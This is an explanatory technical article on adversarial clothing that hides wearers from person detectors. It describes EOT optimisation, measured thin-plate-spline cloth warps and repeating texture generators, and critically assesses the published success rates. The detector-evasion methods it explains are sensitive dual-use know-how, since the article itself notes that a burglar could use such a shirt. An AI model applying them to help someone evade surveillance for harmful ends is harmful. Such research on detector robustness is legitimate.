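# Adversarial clothing textures under cloth folding and body motion

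## How a printed pattern hides a person, and why cloth makes it hard

Adversarial clothing carries a printed pattern meant to stop a person detector from registering the wearer. A person detector is a neural network that draws boxes around the people in an image and gives each box a confidence score. People nearby can still see the wearer, and the pattern often works only against the detector for which it was computed.

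Printed patterns that hide a person grew out of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a neural network gives a wrong answer. Researchers first made them by changing the pixels of digital images by amounts too small to notice. Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, explain that such changes rarely survive a printer and a camera, so the physical versions are bold patterns on things that a person can wear or carry. A shirt also stretches, creases and turns away from the camera as its wearer moves, so a pattern computed on a flat image may stop working once somebody puts it on.

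Most of the people who work on this are computer-vision researchers at universities and companies, and they usually give testing as their reason. Surveillance systems and self-driving cars both depend on detecting people, and *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents physical attacks as a way to evaluate how robust such systems are. There is also military interest, and several of the researchers who developed the clothing pattern in *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science. Privacy is the other motive. Nguyen and colleagues place adversarial garments in a line of counter-surveillance objects that includes LED glasses and a scarf, made by the group Hyphen-Labs, that scrambles computer-vision software. A burglar could use the same shirt, as *Fooling automated surveillance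 cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) pointed out. Most of the later work starts from that paper.

### What a person detector outputs

YOLOv2, the detector that most of the early clothing experiments targeted, processes an image in a single pass. It divides the image into cells of 32 × 32 pixels and outputs five candidate boxes for each cell, so an image of 416 × 416 pixels yields 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidates. Each candidate has a position, a width, a height, an objectness score (how likely the box is to contain any object) and a score for each class, such as person or dog. Faster R-CNN, the other common target, works in two stages. One network proposes boxes that probably contain an object, and another classifies what is in them.

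A detector proposes many candidate boxes for the same person. It discards every box whose score is below a confidence threshold, and among overlapping boxes it keeps the one with the highest score (non-maximum suppression). Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) point out in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* that if a pattern suppresses only the winning box, the next best box takes its place. To hide a person, the pattern has to lower the scores of all the boxes that overlap the body below the threshold, which is why detectors are harder to fool than networks that give one label to a whole image.

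Whether a box is in the right place is a separate matter from its score. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes, and it falls quickly as the boxes move apart. A box of the right size that sits half a width too far to the left has an IoU of one third.

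### What counts as a miss

Researchers report their results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test images or video frames in which the wearer counts as undetected. Studies define "undetected" differently. Xu and colleagues set the confidence threshold at 0.7. Wu and colleagues sorted photographs into success (no box on the person), partial success (a box that covers less than half of the person) and failure. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, count a frame as missed if either the confidence or the IoU falls below its threshold. A confident but badly placed box therefore counts as a miss, and a higher IoU threshold raises the ASR with no change to the garment.

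An ASR also needs a control, because detectors sometimes miss people in ordinary clothes too. The share of frames in which this happens is the ordinary-clothes miss rate. For Xu and colleagues, it was below 3% with both detectors at the 0.7 threshold. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) used heat-recording cameras to compare three outfits on the same volunteers standing in the same places. Indoors, the YOLOv9 detector missed them in 80.11% of cases in adversarial clothing, 7.12% in ordinary clothing, and 26.53% in clothing with a random pattern. Any odd-looking garment may therefore cause some misses without optimisation, so the random pattern is the fairer baseline for judging what the optimisation achieved.

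Researchers test these patterns digitally, by running the detector on computer-made or edited images, and physically, by running it on camera footage of people in printed clothes. The two tests can rank patterns differently. When Xu and colleagues put little weight on smoothness, they got a finely detailed pattern that scored 82% in the digital test and 51% in the physical one. A smoother pattern scored 74% and 57%. The digital score therefore favoured the pattern that worked less well on clothes, probably because a camera a few metres away does not resolve the sharp detail.

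All of these figures are counts of frames, but a surveillance system seldom relies on single frames. In a short review, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) point out that tracking software follows a person through time, so missing the person in one frame may matter little in practice if the next frames restore the track.

### How the pattern is computed

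Computers generate these patterns, and the procedure of Thys and colleagues is still the template. It starts with a square of random pixels and a collection of photographs of pedestrians.

1. Run the detector on the photographs to find out where the people are.
2. Paste the current pattern onto each person, at a fixed spot relative to the box, with a random rotation, size, brightness and contrast and some added noise.
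3. Run the detector again and record how strongly it still responds to the people.
4. Compute, backwards through the whole network, how a small change in each pixel of the pattern would alter that response, and shift the pixels in the direction that lowers it.

The loop then repeats from the second step. Only the pattern changes, and the detector's weights stay fixed. This is gradient descent, the method engineers use to train neural networks, applied to the input. It requires a copy of the detector, including its weights. A pattern computed against one detector often does little against another. In digital tests by Xu and colleagues, patterns made for one of two detectors reached an ASR of only 10 to 13% on the other.

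The quantity that the loop lowers is the loss. Thys and colleagues used a sum of three terms:

$$L=\alpha L_{nps}+\beta L_{tv}+L_{obj}$$

Here $L_{obj}$ is the highest objectness score in the image, $L_{nps}$ measures how far the colours lie from those a printer can produce, and $L_{tv}$ grows with the difference between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth patterns. Thys and colleagues set the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by trial and error. They also tried lowering the "person" score, either alone or multiplied by the objectness score. Both worked less well than lowering objectness alone, and tended to make the detector classify the person as a different object. One pattern made with the product of the two scores looked like a teddy bear, and the detector classified it as one.

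Others changed which scores the attack lowers. Wu and colleagues penalise all candidate boxes at once through the sum $\sum_i \max\{S_i+1,0\}^2$ over the scores $S_i$, so boxes already far below the threshold add nothing to the loss. Xu and colleagues lower the highest person score among the boxes that overlap the wearer. Zhou and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues, lower the confidence of the box with the highest IoU with the true box.

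The random changes in the second step matter as much as the loss. A pattern computed for one exact view fails when the camera moves slightly. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, worked out the general remedy and called it expectation over transformation (EOT): optimise the average result over many random changes of view, light and shape. They wrote it for image classifiers, with an added term that kept the altered object looking like the original. Clothing designers usually drop that term, since a shirt may look like anything, and the version for detectors is

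$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[f(t(x_i,\delta))\big]+\lambda\,g(\delta)$$

where $\delta$ is the pattern, $x_1,\dots,x_M$ are the training images, $t$ is a random transformation that places the pattern in the image, $T$ is the range of transformations from which the computer draws, $f$ is the detector's response to the person, and $\lambda g(\delta)$ is the penalty for rough patterns. Nobody can compute the average $\mathbb{E}$ exactly. At each step the computer draws some fresh transformations, calculates the gradient for each and uses the mean.

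EOT works well within its range $T$. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle whose colouring they had optimised over arbitrary rotations, and a classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. They claim no guarantee outside $T$. Widening $T$ requires a stronger pattern, and for some ranges no pattern works throughout, so a designer of adversarial clothing has to choose which transformations to include. Thys and colleagues included rotation of up to 20 degrees each way, scaling, noise, and changes in brightness and contrast. Six years later, Zhou and colleagues randomised the camera position, the walking direction and speed, the lighting, the background, and the softness, bending stiffness and density of the fabric.

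### From a cardboard card to a T-shirt

Before 2019, physical attacks on detectors mainly targeted stop signs, which are flat, rigid and all alike. Thys and colleagues targeted people, who differ in build, clothes and pose. They printed their pattern on a card of about 40 × 40 cm, which a person held in front of the body. In the digital test, with the threshold at 0.4, YOLOv2 still found 26.46% of people partly covered by the pattern, compared with 87.14% for a patch of random noise. They did not report a count for the printed card, only a video and some example frames in which it "seems to work quite well". They noticed that the card had to be near the centre of the body, where it had always been placed in training. They suggested that the technique, combined with a good clothing simulation, could produce a T-shirt print.

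Xu and colleagues tried the T-shirt a year later without a simulation, and it worked poorly. They ran the published code of Thys and colleagues on their own training videos, at their own print size, printed the result on a white T-shirt and filmed people walking in it. The attack success rate (ASR) against YOLOv2 averaged 18%, with 19% indoors and 17% both outdoors and in places absent from the training videos. Against Faster R-CNN it was 14%.

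Printing does not explain the result, because the same pattern had reached only 24% in the digital test, before it was printed on fabric. The threshold does not explain it either. It was 0.7 here and 0.4 in 2019, and a higher threshold makes it easier for the detector to miss a person. The most likely cause is the walking bodies in the videos, though the new training data and print size may also have contributed.

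Printed clothing can do better than 18%, however. The best sweatshirts of Wu and colleagues reached a success rate of about 50% against YOLOv2 without any model of cloth. They tested the sweatshirts in still photographs of one person, taken from the front and back at two distances, which is a much easier test than walking past a camera. Some of their prints also covered the whole shirt.

### What wearing does to a print

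*3D Invisible Cloak* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2020) separates the changes that any printed sheet undergoes (size in the image, rotation in the plane, brightness, noise) from four that come with wearing it: the curve of the body, wrinkles, the viewing angle, and objects that cover part of the print. Nguyen and colleagues add the loss of fine detail in printing and the differences between cameras. Motion blur also belongs on the list. The table pairs each effect with the simple image changes a designer might use to imitate it.

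| Effect | Nearest simple imitation | What the imitation leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| In-plane stretching | Scaling along one direction | Stretch that differs between chest and waist |
| Creases | None | Narrow bands where the print tilts away and darkens |
| Folds that hide part of the print | None | Missing strips, with distant parts of the pattern now side by side |
| Rotation out of view | Horizontal squeezing, for small turns | The far edge shrinks faster, then vanishes behind the body |
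| Occlusion by arms | None, unless the designer blanks out random regions | The shape and movement of a real arm |
| Shading | Brightness and contrast | A light side and a dark side on the same print |
| Motion blur | Even blurring | Smearing in one direction, stronger on parts that swing |
| Colour shift in printing | A colour correction | Differences from one print run to the next |

Any combination of rotation, scaling and shifting moves each point $p$ of the print to $Ap+b$, where $A$ is a 2 × 2 matrix and $b$ a shift, so six numbers describe the whole change. Straight lines stay straight, and evenly spaced marks along a line stay evenly spaced, but neither is true when cloth deforms. A fold is harder still to model because it removes a strip of the pattern from view, while even a flexible, smooth warp can only squeeze the strip.

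When the wearer turns, the printed pattern appears compressed by different amounts across its width. Suppose the torso is roughly a cylinder and the camera is far away. A narrow vertical strip of the print at angle $\varphi$ from the line of sight then appears at $\cos\varphi$ of its true width. If a chest print reaches 40 degrees to either side, both edges appear at 77% of their true width when the wearer faces the camera. After a turn of 30 degrees, one edge appears at 98% and the other at 34%, so no single scaling factor fits both. Beyond 50 degrees, the far edge is out of view, and no change to the visible part of the print can bring it back.

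Colour is the easier part of the problem. Xu and colleagues printed 960 colours on a T-shirt, photographed it with a phone and fitted a formula that predicts the printed colour from the digital one. They then included this formula in the optimisation. Zhou and colleagues restricted the pattern from the start to colours that the printer can reproduce.

The camera also weakens the pattern, even without cloth. Wu and colleagues dressed printed photographs of people in small paper patches, "paper dolls" that they could rearrange easily. The patches reproduced the patterns faithfully, but the dolls did only slightly better than large printed posters and much worse than the digital versions. The researchers concluded that pixelation, compression and the camera's processing cause most of the gap between digital and physical results. They also tested patches with two levels of crumpling, but tests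 on still pictures don't show how much more a moving body would weaken the pattern. Xue and colleagues trained their pattern on simulated wrinkles and curvature, and report success rates of up to 100% in static physical tests and 77% in dynamic ones.

The nearest thing to a measurement of how well simple transformations work comes from a second T-shirt that Xu and colleagues tested. They optimised its pattern over scaling, rotation, brightness, blur and the printed-colour formula, which is their full method without the model of cloth. The shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 37% of frames on average, about twice the 18% for the older pattern, but the loss and the colour handling had also changed, so the transformations may not account for all of the gain. Xu and colleagues attributed the remaining detections to wrinkles that change constantly as a person moves. To measure those wrinkles on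 a real shirt, they used thin-plate splines, which are smooth warps fixed by the displacements of a few control points.

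## Thin-plate-spline warps measured from a checkerboard T-shirt

Plain cotton has almost no features a camera can track, so Xu and colleagues printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt to measure how the cloth moves. Software finds the corners of the squares in each frame, and a thin-plate spline (TPS) uses their movements to estimate how the cloth between them moved. The resulting warps come from a real shirt on moving bodies, and a designer can apply them to any new pattern on a computer without filming again.

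Xu, Zhang and colleagues first described the procedure in *Evading Real-Time Person Detectors by Adversarial T-shirt*, a preprint from October 2019. The 2020 version, published at the computer-vision conference ECCV, keeps the spline and adds more footage and the printed-colour formula. The figures below come from the 2020 version unless the text cites the preprint.

### From footage to matched corners

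The actors walked through an office, a lift, a hallway and two streets, some alone and some with other people. Xu and colleagues filmed them with an iPhone in clips of 5 to 10 seconds, shrank the frames to 416 × 416 pixels, and chose one frame as the anchor for measuring the others.

Camera-calibration software, which also works from pictures of a checkerboard, located all 8 × 16 = 128 corners in most frames. Each corner served as a control point, a point whose position before and after the deformation is known. In some frames the software missed a few corners, presumably because an arm, a crease or motion blur obscured them.

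Between two frames the walker has also moved, so the whole checkerboard sits somewhere else in the picture, perhaps larger or at a slant. To remove this overall movement, somebody marks four corner points of the printed area by hand in each frame, and a perspective transform carries the four points of one frame onto the four points of the other:

$$x'=\frac{h_1x+h_2y+h_3}{h_7x+h_8y+1},\qquad y'=\frac{h_4x+h_5y+h_6}{h_7x+h_8y+1}$$

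A perspective transformation describes how the image of a flat, rigid board changes when the board or the camera moves. It has eight unknowns, and four pairs of points supply the eight equations needed to solve for them. Because it keeps straight lines straight, it accounts for walking and distance but not for wrinkles. It is also laborious, since marking four points in each of the 1,469 training frames takes almost 5,900 marks.

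With the two frames aligned, the program pairs each corner in the anchor frame with the nearest corner in the other frame, provided the distance between them is within a set tolerance. This works worst where the cloth has deformed most. If a crease has pulled a corner more than half a square from its expected place, the program can pair it with a neighbouring corner instead. A tight tolerance removes some of these errors but also discards correct pairs that have moved a long way. Either way, the spline has to estimate the warp in the most crumpled parts of the shirt from the smoother cloth around them. Xu and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

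### The spline

Let $p=(\phi,\psi)$ be a point in the anchor frame, with $\phi$ its horizontal and $\psi$ its vertical coordinate, and let $\hat p_1,\dots,\hat p_n$ be the control points. The spline gives the displacement of $p$ along one axis:

$$\Delta(p)=a_0+a_1\phi+a_2\psi+\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,U(\lVert \hat p_i-p\rVert),\qquad U(r)=r^2\log r$$

The computer fits this formula separately for the horizontal and vertical displacements, so each has its own coefficients. The terms with $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the affine part, which lets the two fits together shift, scale, rotate and shear the print. All of the bending comes from the sum, where $c_i$ sets how strongly control point $i$ bends its surroundings.

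The name comes from a physical picture. Bookstein (1989), in *Principal Warps*, used these splines to compare biological shapes, and he starts from an endless flat sheet of thin steel, fixed at a few points to given heights above a table. The sheet settles into the shape that needs the least bending energy, which for small deflections is proportional to

$$\iint\left[\left(\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x^2}\right)^2+2\left(\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x\,\partial y}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial y^2}\right)^2\right]dx\,dy$$

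where $f$ is the height of the sheet. The formula for $\Delta$ is the exact solution to this problem. To make a warp out of it, Bookstein treats the height at each point as a distance to move within the picture. Of all the smooth displacements that carry the control points to their new places, the spline therefore has the smallest total bending. Shifting, stretching or shearing the whole print costs no energy, just as tilting a steel sheet does not bend it.

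Finding the coefficients takes one system of linear equations per axis:

$$\begin{bmatrix}K&P\\P^{T}&0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}c\\a\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}\hat\Delta\\0\end{bmatrix}$$

Here $K_{ij}=U(\lVert\hat p_i-\hat p_j\rVert)$, row $i$ of $P$ is $(1,\hat\phi_i,\hat\psi_i)$, and $\hat\Delta$ lists the measured displacements of the control points along that axis. The top rows require the spline to move each control point by the measured amount. The bottom three rows are the side conditions:

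$$\sum_i c_i=0,\qquad \sum_i c_i\hat\phi_i=0,\qquad \sum_i c_i\hat\psi_i=0$$

Without these conditions, the problem would have more unknowns than equations, and the warp could grow without limit away from the control points because $U(r)$ does. *Approximate Thin Plate Spline Mappings* (Donato and Belongie, 2002), from which Xu and colleagues took the system, derives the conditions by requiring the total bending to be finite.

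A warp fitted to all 128 corners has 128 weights and 3 affine coefficients per axis, or 2 × 131 = 262 numbers in total. Six side conditions leave 256 of them free, which equals the number of displacements, two for each corner. By comparison, an affine transform has six parameters and a perspective transform has eight.

Because the counts match, the spline passes exactly through every measured corner, including any that the software located a pixel or two off. For noisy measurements, Donato and Belongie describe accepting small errors at the control points in return for a smoother warp. Xu and colleagues' system has no smoothing term, so a misplaced corner distorts the warp around it.

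### A worked example with four points

Four control points, at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the left and right points move straight up by 1 and the top and bottom points move straight down by 1.

By symmetry the left and right points share one weight, $c$, and the top and bottom points have the weight $-c$. These satisfy all three side conditions, and the affine coefficients are zero. The remaining requirement is that the point (1, 0) moves by 1. Its distance to itself is 0, where $U$ is 0. The opposite point is 2 away, and $U(2)=4\log 2$. The other two are $\sqrt2$ away, and $U(\sqrt2)=\log 2$. So

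$$c\cdot 4\log 2-2c\log 2=1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad c=\frac{1}{2\log 2}\approx 0.721$$

The point (0.5, 0), halfway from the centre to the right-hand control point, then moves as follows.

| Control point | Distance from (0.5, 0) | $U$ | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | −0.173 | +0.721 | −0.125 |
| (−1, 0) | 1.5 | 0.912 | +0.721 | +0.658 |
| (0, 1) | 1.118 | 0.139 | −0.721 | −0.101 |
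| (0, −1) | 1.118 | 0.139 | −0.721 | −0.101 |
| Total | | | | about +0.33 |

A straight-line estimate between the centre, which does not move, and the control point, which moves by 1, would give 0.5. The spline gives a smaller value because its displacement changes slowly near the centre and faster further out. The control point on the far side of the square contributes most, so no part of the warp is purely local, and one badly measured corner on the left of a shirt slightly changes the print on the right.

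At (10, 0), far outside the square, the values of $U$ for the four control points are about 178, 290, 233 and 233. Because of the side conditions, these values nearly cancel after weighting, and the displacement is only 1.44.

### Inside the optimisation

The designer now has a set of measured warps and needs a pattern that works under all of them. Xu and colleagues build each training image $x_i'$ from a frame of the checkerboard footage:

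$$x_i'=t_{env}\Big(A+t\big(B-C+t_{color}(M_{c,i}\circ t_{TPS}(\delta+\mu v))\big)\Big)$$

Starting from the innermost term of the formula, the computer adds random noise $\mu v$, with $\mu=0.03$, to the flat pattern $\delta$ and warps the result with a measured spline, $t_{TPS}$. The mask $M_{c,i}$, which is 1 inside the shirt's printed region and 0 elsewhere, crops the warped pattern. The map $t_{color}$ replaces each digital colour with the colour it would have on fabric. $B$ is the part of the frame that contains the person and $C$ is the shirt region, so $B-C$ is the person with the checkerboard blanked out, and the new pattern fills the gap. The transformation $t$ then scales the whole person by a factor of 0.5 to 2 and the contrast by a factor of 0.8 to 1.2, makes small changes in brightness and adds some blur. Finally, the computer adds the background $A$ and adjusts the brightness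 of the complete frame with $t_{env}$.

The method then applies expectation over transformation (EOT) as before, but also averages over the splines, which stay fixed while the pattern changes. For a given spline, each pixel of the warped print is a fixed mixture of a few pattern pixels, so the gradient can pass back through the warp to the flat pattern. Xu and colleagues optimised the pattern for 5,000 passes over the training data.

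At every step, the computer can draw a new random scale or contrast from a continuous range, but it can only choose a spline among those measured from the footage.

Xu and colleagues also extended the method to two detectors at once. For $N$ detectors, with $\varphi_i(\delta)$ the average loss against detector $i$, they solve

$$\min_\delta\ \max_w\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\varphi_i(\delta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\Big\lVert w-\frac{\mathbf 1}{N}\Big\rVert^2+\lambda g(\delta)$$

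where the weights $w_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1, and $\lambda g(\delta)$ is again the penalty for rough patterns. The inner maximisation shifts weight towards whichever detector still finds the wearer, and the term with $\gamma$ pulls the weights back towards equality.

### How much the spline adds

The footage consists of 40 videos with 2,003 frames in total. Xu and colleagues describe all 40 as training data in the main text, but in the appendix they split them into 30 for training (1,469 frames) and 10 for the digital test (534 frames). The appendix is probably right, since the paper also describes a digital test set of 10 videos and the frame counts add up. For the physical test, they filmed another 24 videos (928 frames) at a different time, with two or three people in view, one of them wearing the printed shirt.

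In the digital test, and presumably in the physical one, a frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the person in the adversarial shirt and found the person in ordinary clothes. This excludes frames in which the detector misses everyone.

To isolate the spline's effect, Xu and colleagues compared the shirt made with their full method to one whose pattern they had optimised in the same way but without the spline. The shirt made without the spline had hidden its wearer in 37% of frames.

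| Detector | Test | ASR without the spline | ASR with the spline |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | Digital | 48% | 74% |
| YOLOv2 | Physical | 37% | 57% |
| Faster R-CNN | Digital | 34% | 61% |
| Faster R-CNN | Physical | 26% | 47% |

The spline added 26 or 27 percentage points to the attack success rate (ASR) in the digital tests and 20 or 21 in the physical ones. The gain appeared with both detectors and in every setting of the main physical test (indoors, outdoors, and in places with people absent from the training data), where it ranged from 11 to 25 points. The two patterns differ only in the use of the spline, so the comparison is good evidence that modelling the deformation helps. The results date from 2020 and cover two detectors from the mid-2010s, so they are no basis for predicting how the shirt would perform against a current detector.

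The size of the gain is less certain. Frames from one video resemble each other, so 928 frames carry much less information than 928 separate photographs. On the most pessimistic assumption, that each of the 24 videos counts as a single all-or-nothing observation, the standard error of the 57% would be about 10 points. Xu and colleagues give no error bars. The spline helped less when they filmed five new people against busy backgrounds. Against YOLOv2, it raised the ASR from 69% to 73% in an office, from 53% to 65% in a car park, and from 51% to 54% at a crossroads. Without the spline, the shirt reached 69% in that office but only 39% indoors in the main test, so some difference in the filming, perhaps the distance or the way people walked, evidently mattered as much as the spline.

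The preprint by Xu and colleagues also reported higher figures against YOLOv2, at 79% in the digital test and 63% in the physical one, the latter from only 10 test videos. The older pattern of Thys and colleagues, printed on a T-shirt, scored 27% in the preprint and 18% in the published version. The methods ranked in the same order in both versions, but the drops of 5 to 9 points give some idea of how much such figures vary with the footage and settings.

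In each of the table's four pairs of digital and physical results, the physical ASR is about 77% of the digital one (57 against 74, 37 against 48, 47 against 61 and 26 against 34). Printing and wearing the pattern reduced its success rate by about a quarter, with or without the spline. If the spline had made the pattern less sensitive to the differences between the simulation and a real shirt, the shirt with the spline should have kept a larger share. A likely explanation is that the digital test contained the same kind of smooth warp, because its videos also came from the checkerboard footage. Training with the spline would then help with the smooth part of the deformation in both tests, and both patterns would lose the same proportion to everything else, such as fine creases, shadows and the camera.

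Against YOLOv2, the spline's advantage was 25 points indoors (64% versus 39%) but only 11 points outdoors (47% versus 36%). Xu and colleagues attribute the weaker outdoor result to changes in lighting. That is consistent with the spline modeling the cloth's shape but not how light falls on it, although wind or a different walking pace could have had the same effect.

Against a detector that the pattern had not targeted, the digital ASR was 10 to 13% with or without the spline. Optimising against both detectors together with the shifting weights gave 47% against Faster R-CNN and 53% against YOLOv2, while equal weights gave 32% and 60%. Without the spline, the shifting weights gave 32% and 27%, so the warps helped here as well. Even with the spline, the ASR of the shifting-weight pattern was 14 points lower against Faster R-CNN and 21 points lower against YOLOv2 than that of a pattern made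 for that detector alone.

Xu and colleagues compared a shirt pattern trained on warps measured from real footage with one trained on no warps. They did not test a pattern trained on random smooth warps of about the same size, which would require no checkerboard, filming or hand-marked points. If random warps worked equally well, the gain from the spline would come from variety in the training images and would tell us little about whether the measured warps resemble real cloth.

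### How closely the warp follows the cloth

Xu and colleagues give only one illustration of the spline's accuracy, which shows a real frame of the checkerboard shirt beside the spline's prediction of that frame from another. The two look alike, but the paper does not give an error in pixels or centimetres. One illustration is not enough to support the claim in Nguyen and colleagues' 2023 survey that the method maps the pattern onto the body "precisely with actual deformation such as wrinkles". They also describe the spline as a map from a flat patch to a three-dimensional appearance, but it maps two-dimensional coordinates to other two-dimensional coordinates.

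The existing footage would have made it easy to measure the spline's error. The spline fits its control points exactly, so the error has to be measured at other points. A fair test would fit the spline to half of the corners and measure how far the other half land from their predicted positions. Later work has extended the spline without settling how accurate it is. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023), for example, applies splines to 3D garment meshes to narrow the gap between digital and real objects, but it reports its results as attack success, which is only indirect evidence of geometric accuracy.

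The spacing of the checkerboard corners limits which folds the warp can capture. Xu and colleagues do not give the size of the checkerboard, but if its 16 rows of corners spanned 40 cm of shirt, neighbouring rows would be about 2.7 cm apart. Points at that spacing cannot capture ripples less than about 5 cm apart, and many creases on a loose T-shirt are narrower than that. A crease that lies between two corners and moves neither of them does not affect the spline.

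If the crease does pull the corners together, the spline represents the hidden fabric as compressed fabric. Suppose a fold hides 1 cm of the 2.7 cm between two corners. On the real shirt, the camera sees the other 1.7 cm of print at full width. The spline instead squeezes all 2.7 cm into the 1.7 cm gap, so every part of the pattern stays visible at 63% of its width. Optimising a pattern under such warps therefore exposes it to a lot of compression but hardly any missing strips.

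The assumption of least bending also suits steel better than cotton. The spline's formula assigns the most energy to sharp bends, and Bookstein notes that the idealised plate ignores gravity and the energy of deformation within its own plane. T-shirt fabric bends very easily, resists stretching more strongly, and hangs under its own weight, so slack gathers in narrow creases. Where there are no measured corners, the spline draws a gentle, wide curve, but the cloth has likely wrinkled.

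The square in the worked example shows what happens when the cloth folds over. Its centre does not move, since all four control points are at distance 1 from it and $U(1)=0$. The top control point moves down by 1 and lands on the centre, so two places on the print share one spot in the image. Between them, the warped print rises to a height of about 0.18 and then comes back down, which means the formula has folded the sheet. On a real shirt one layer would hide the other, but the spline has two output coordinates and no depth, so it cannot show which layer is in front. Bookstein worked through the same square with displacements a quarter as large, and it turned into a kite without folding. He states that the map remains smooth and reversible "as long as it does not fold" and that folds do not arise in the biological data for which he intended it, but they are common in clothing.

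The method does not reproduce shadows. The warp moves colours without changing them, and the random changes of brightness and contrast apply to the whole person or the whole frame, so a crease never becomes a dark line and one side of the chest is never darker than the other. The footage did record this shading, which would have been easy to measure on the white squares of the checkerboard, where any variation in brightness comes from the light. But the term $C$ in the formula blanks out the shirt region, which removes the shading before the new pattern is added.

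Outside the checkerboard, the warp is extrapolated. Far from the control points the bending part levels off, as it did at (10, 0), and the warp becomes nearly affine. This is probably harmless for the edges of the print just beyond the outermost corners, but not for the sleeves and sides of the shirt, where the spline has no control points. A chest print leaves those areas blank anyway.

The collection contains only the deformations that the camera caught. The training clips show people walking, so the collection includes folds from leaning over a desk or stretches from raising an arm only if someone happened to do so on camera. Xu and colleagues filmed people crouching, sitting and running for a separate test, and the ASR varied widely with the pose. The collection also comes from one kind of T-shirt. A stiffer or looser garment would crease differently and need its own checkerboard and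 filming. The range of views is also limited, because the program can measure a warp only while the camera sees the checkerboard.

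## Repeating textures that cover the whole garment

When a person wearing a print on the chest turns, the camera sees only part of the print, and from behind it sees none. No cloth model can fix this. Hu, Huang and colleagues call it the segment-missing problem in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022). They address it with AdvTexture, a fabric printed with a repeating pattern. A tailor can cut any garment from it, and some of the pattern faces the camera from every side.

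Hu and colleagues also considered a 3D model of the body and the garment, but argued that rendering software could not easily reproduce how clothes deform. Instead, like Thys and colleagues, they pasted flat pieces of the pattern onto photographs of pedestrians and randomly varied the scale, contrast, brightness and noise. They also bent each piece with a random thin-plate spline, the only cloth deformation they list. These warps do not come from footage of a real shirt and, like the measured warps of Xu and colleagues, do not reproduce shadows or hidden folds. Hu and colleagues did not test a version without the spline, so its contribution is unknown.

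### A generator for cloth of any size

Hu and colleagues tried to make such a fabric by optimising one large picture of 900 × 900 pixels so that every part of it would work. Each step improved a random window of 150 × 150 pixels. The result did little better than random colours, probably because each step improved only 1/36 of the picture.

They therefore trained a generator, a neural network that turns random numbers into patterns. Its input is a grid with 128 random numbers in each cell. All seven layers are convolutions, which compute each output value from a small neighbourhood of the input and use the same weights everywhere. In training, a 9 × 9 grid produces a 324 × 324 pixel image. A larger grid produces a pattern for a larger piece of fabric, with no further training.

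A convolutional generator applies the same operation at every position. Hu and colleagues prove that, as a result, windows of a given size follow the same probability distribution wherever they are cut from the fabric, except near its borders. If the generator has learned to make small windows that hide people from a detector, windows from the middle of a long bolt of cloth should hide people equally well on average.

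The training has to produce patterns that are both effective and varied. Hu and colleagues define an energy $U$ for each piece of pattern $\tilde\tau$ and aim for a generator that produces low-energy pieces most often:

$$p_{adv}(\tilde\tau)=\frac{e^{-U(\tilde\tau)}}{Z},\qquad U=\frac{1}{\beta}\left(U_{obj}+\alpha U_{TV}\right)$$

Here $U_{obj}$ is the average confidence of the detector's boxes, $U_{TV}$ measures roughness, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights, and $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the generator's distribution $q$ lies from $p_{adv}$:

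$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{adv})=-H(q)+\mathbb{E}_{q}[U]+\log Z$$

The average energy $\mathbb{E}_q[U]$ falls as the patterns hide people better. The entropy $H(q)$ grows with the variety of the patterns and has a minus sign, so more variety also lowers the divergence. Entropy is hard to compute directly, but because the random numbers fully determine the pattern, it equals, up to a constant, the mutual information between the two, a measure of how well one predicts the other. A small auxiliary network estimates this by learning to distinguish patterns paired with their own random numbers from patterns paired with others. Without the entropy term, the generator could produce the same pattern for every input, leaving no alternatives to choose from afterwards.

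### Searching for one tile

The generator turns a random grid into a random piece of fabric, and some pieces hide people better than others. Hu and colleagues therefore freeze the generator and search for the best input, a block of 4 × 4 cells (2,048 numbers in all) that they repeat to fill a grid of any size.

The generator needs a grid of 9 × 9 cells, so the program reads the small block cyclically, continuing at the left edge when it runs off the right and at the top when it runs off the bottom. Joining opposite edges of a square gives a torus, the surface of a doughnut, so the technique is called toroidal cropping. Each step starts at a random position on the torus, so the joins are optimised as often as the middle and the finished fabric has no visible seam between repeats. If every cell yields the same number of pixels, each cell is 324 / 9 = 36 pixels wide, and the pattern repeats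 every 144 pixels.

Repetition guarantees that the camera sees the whole pattern as soon as it sees an area the size of one tile. Let $\tau$ be a tile of $L\times L$ pixels. A window of the same size, with its corner at any point $(a,b)$ of the repeating fabric, shows

$$W(u,v)=\tau\big((a+u)\bmod L,\ (b+v)\bmod L\big),\qquad 0\le u,v<L$$

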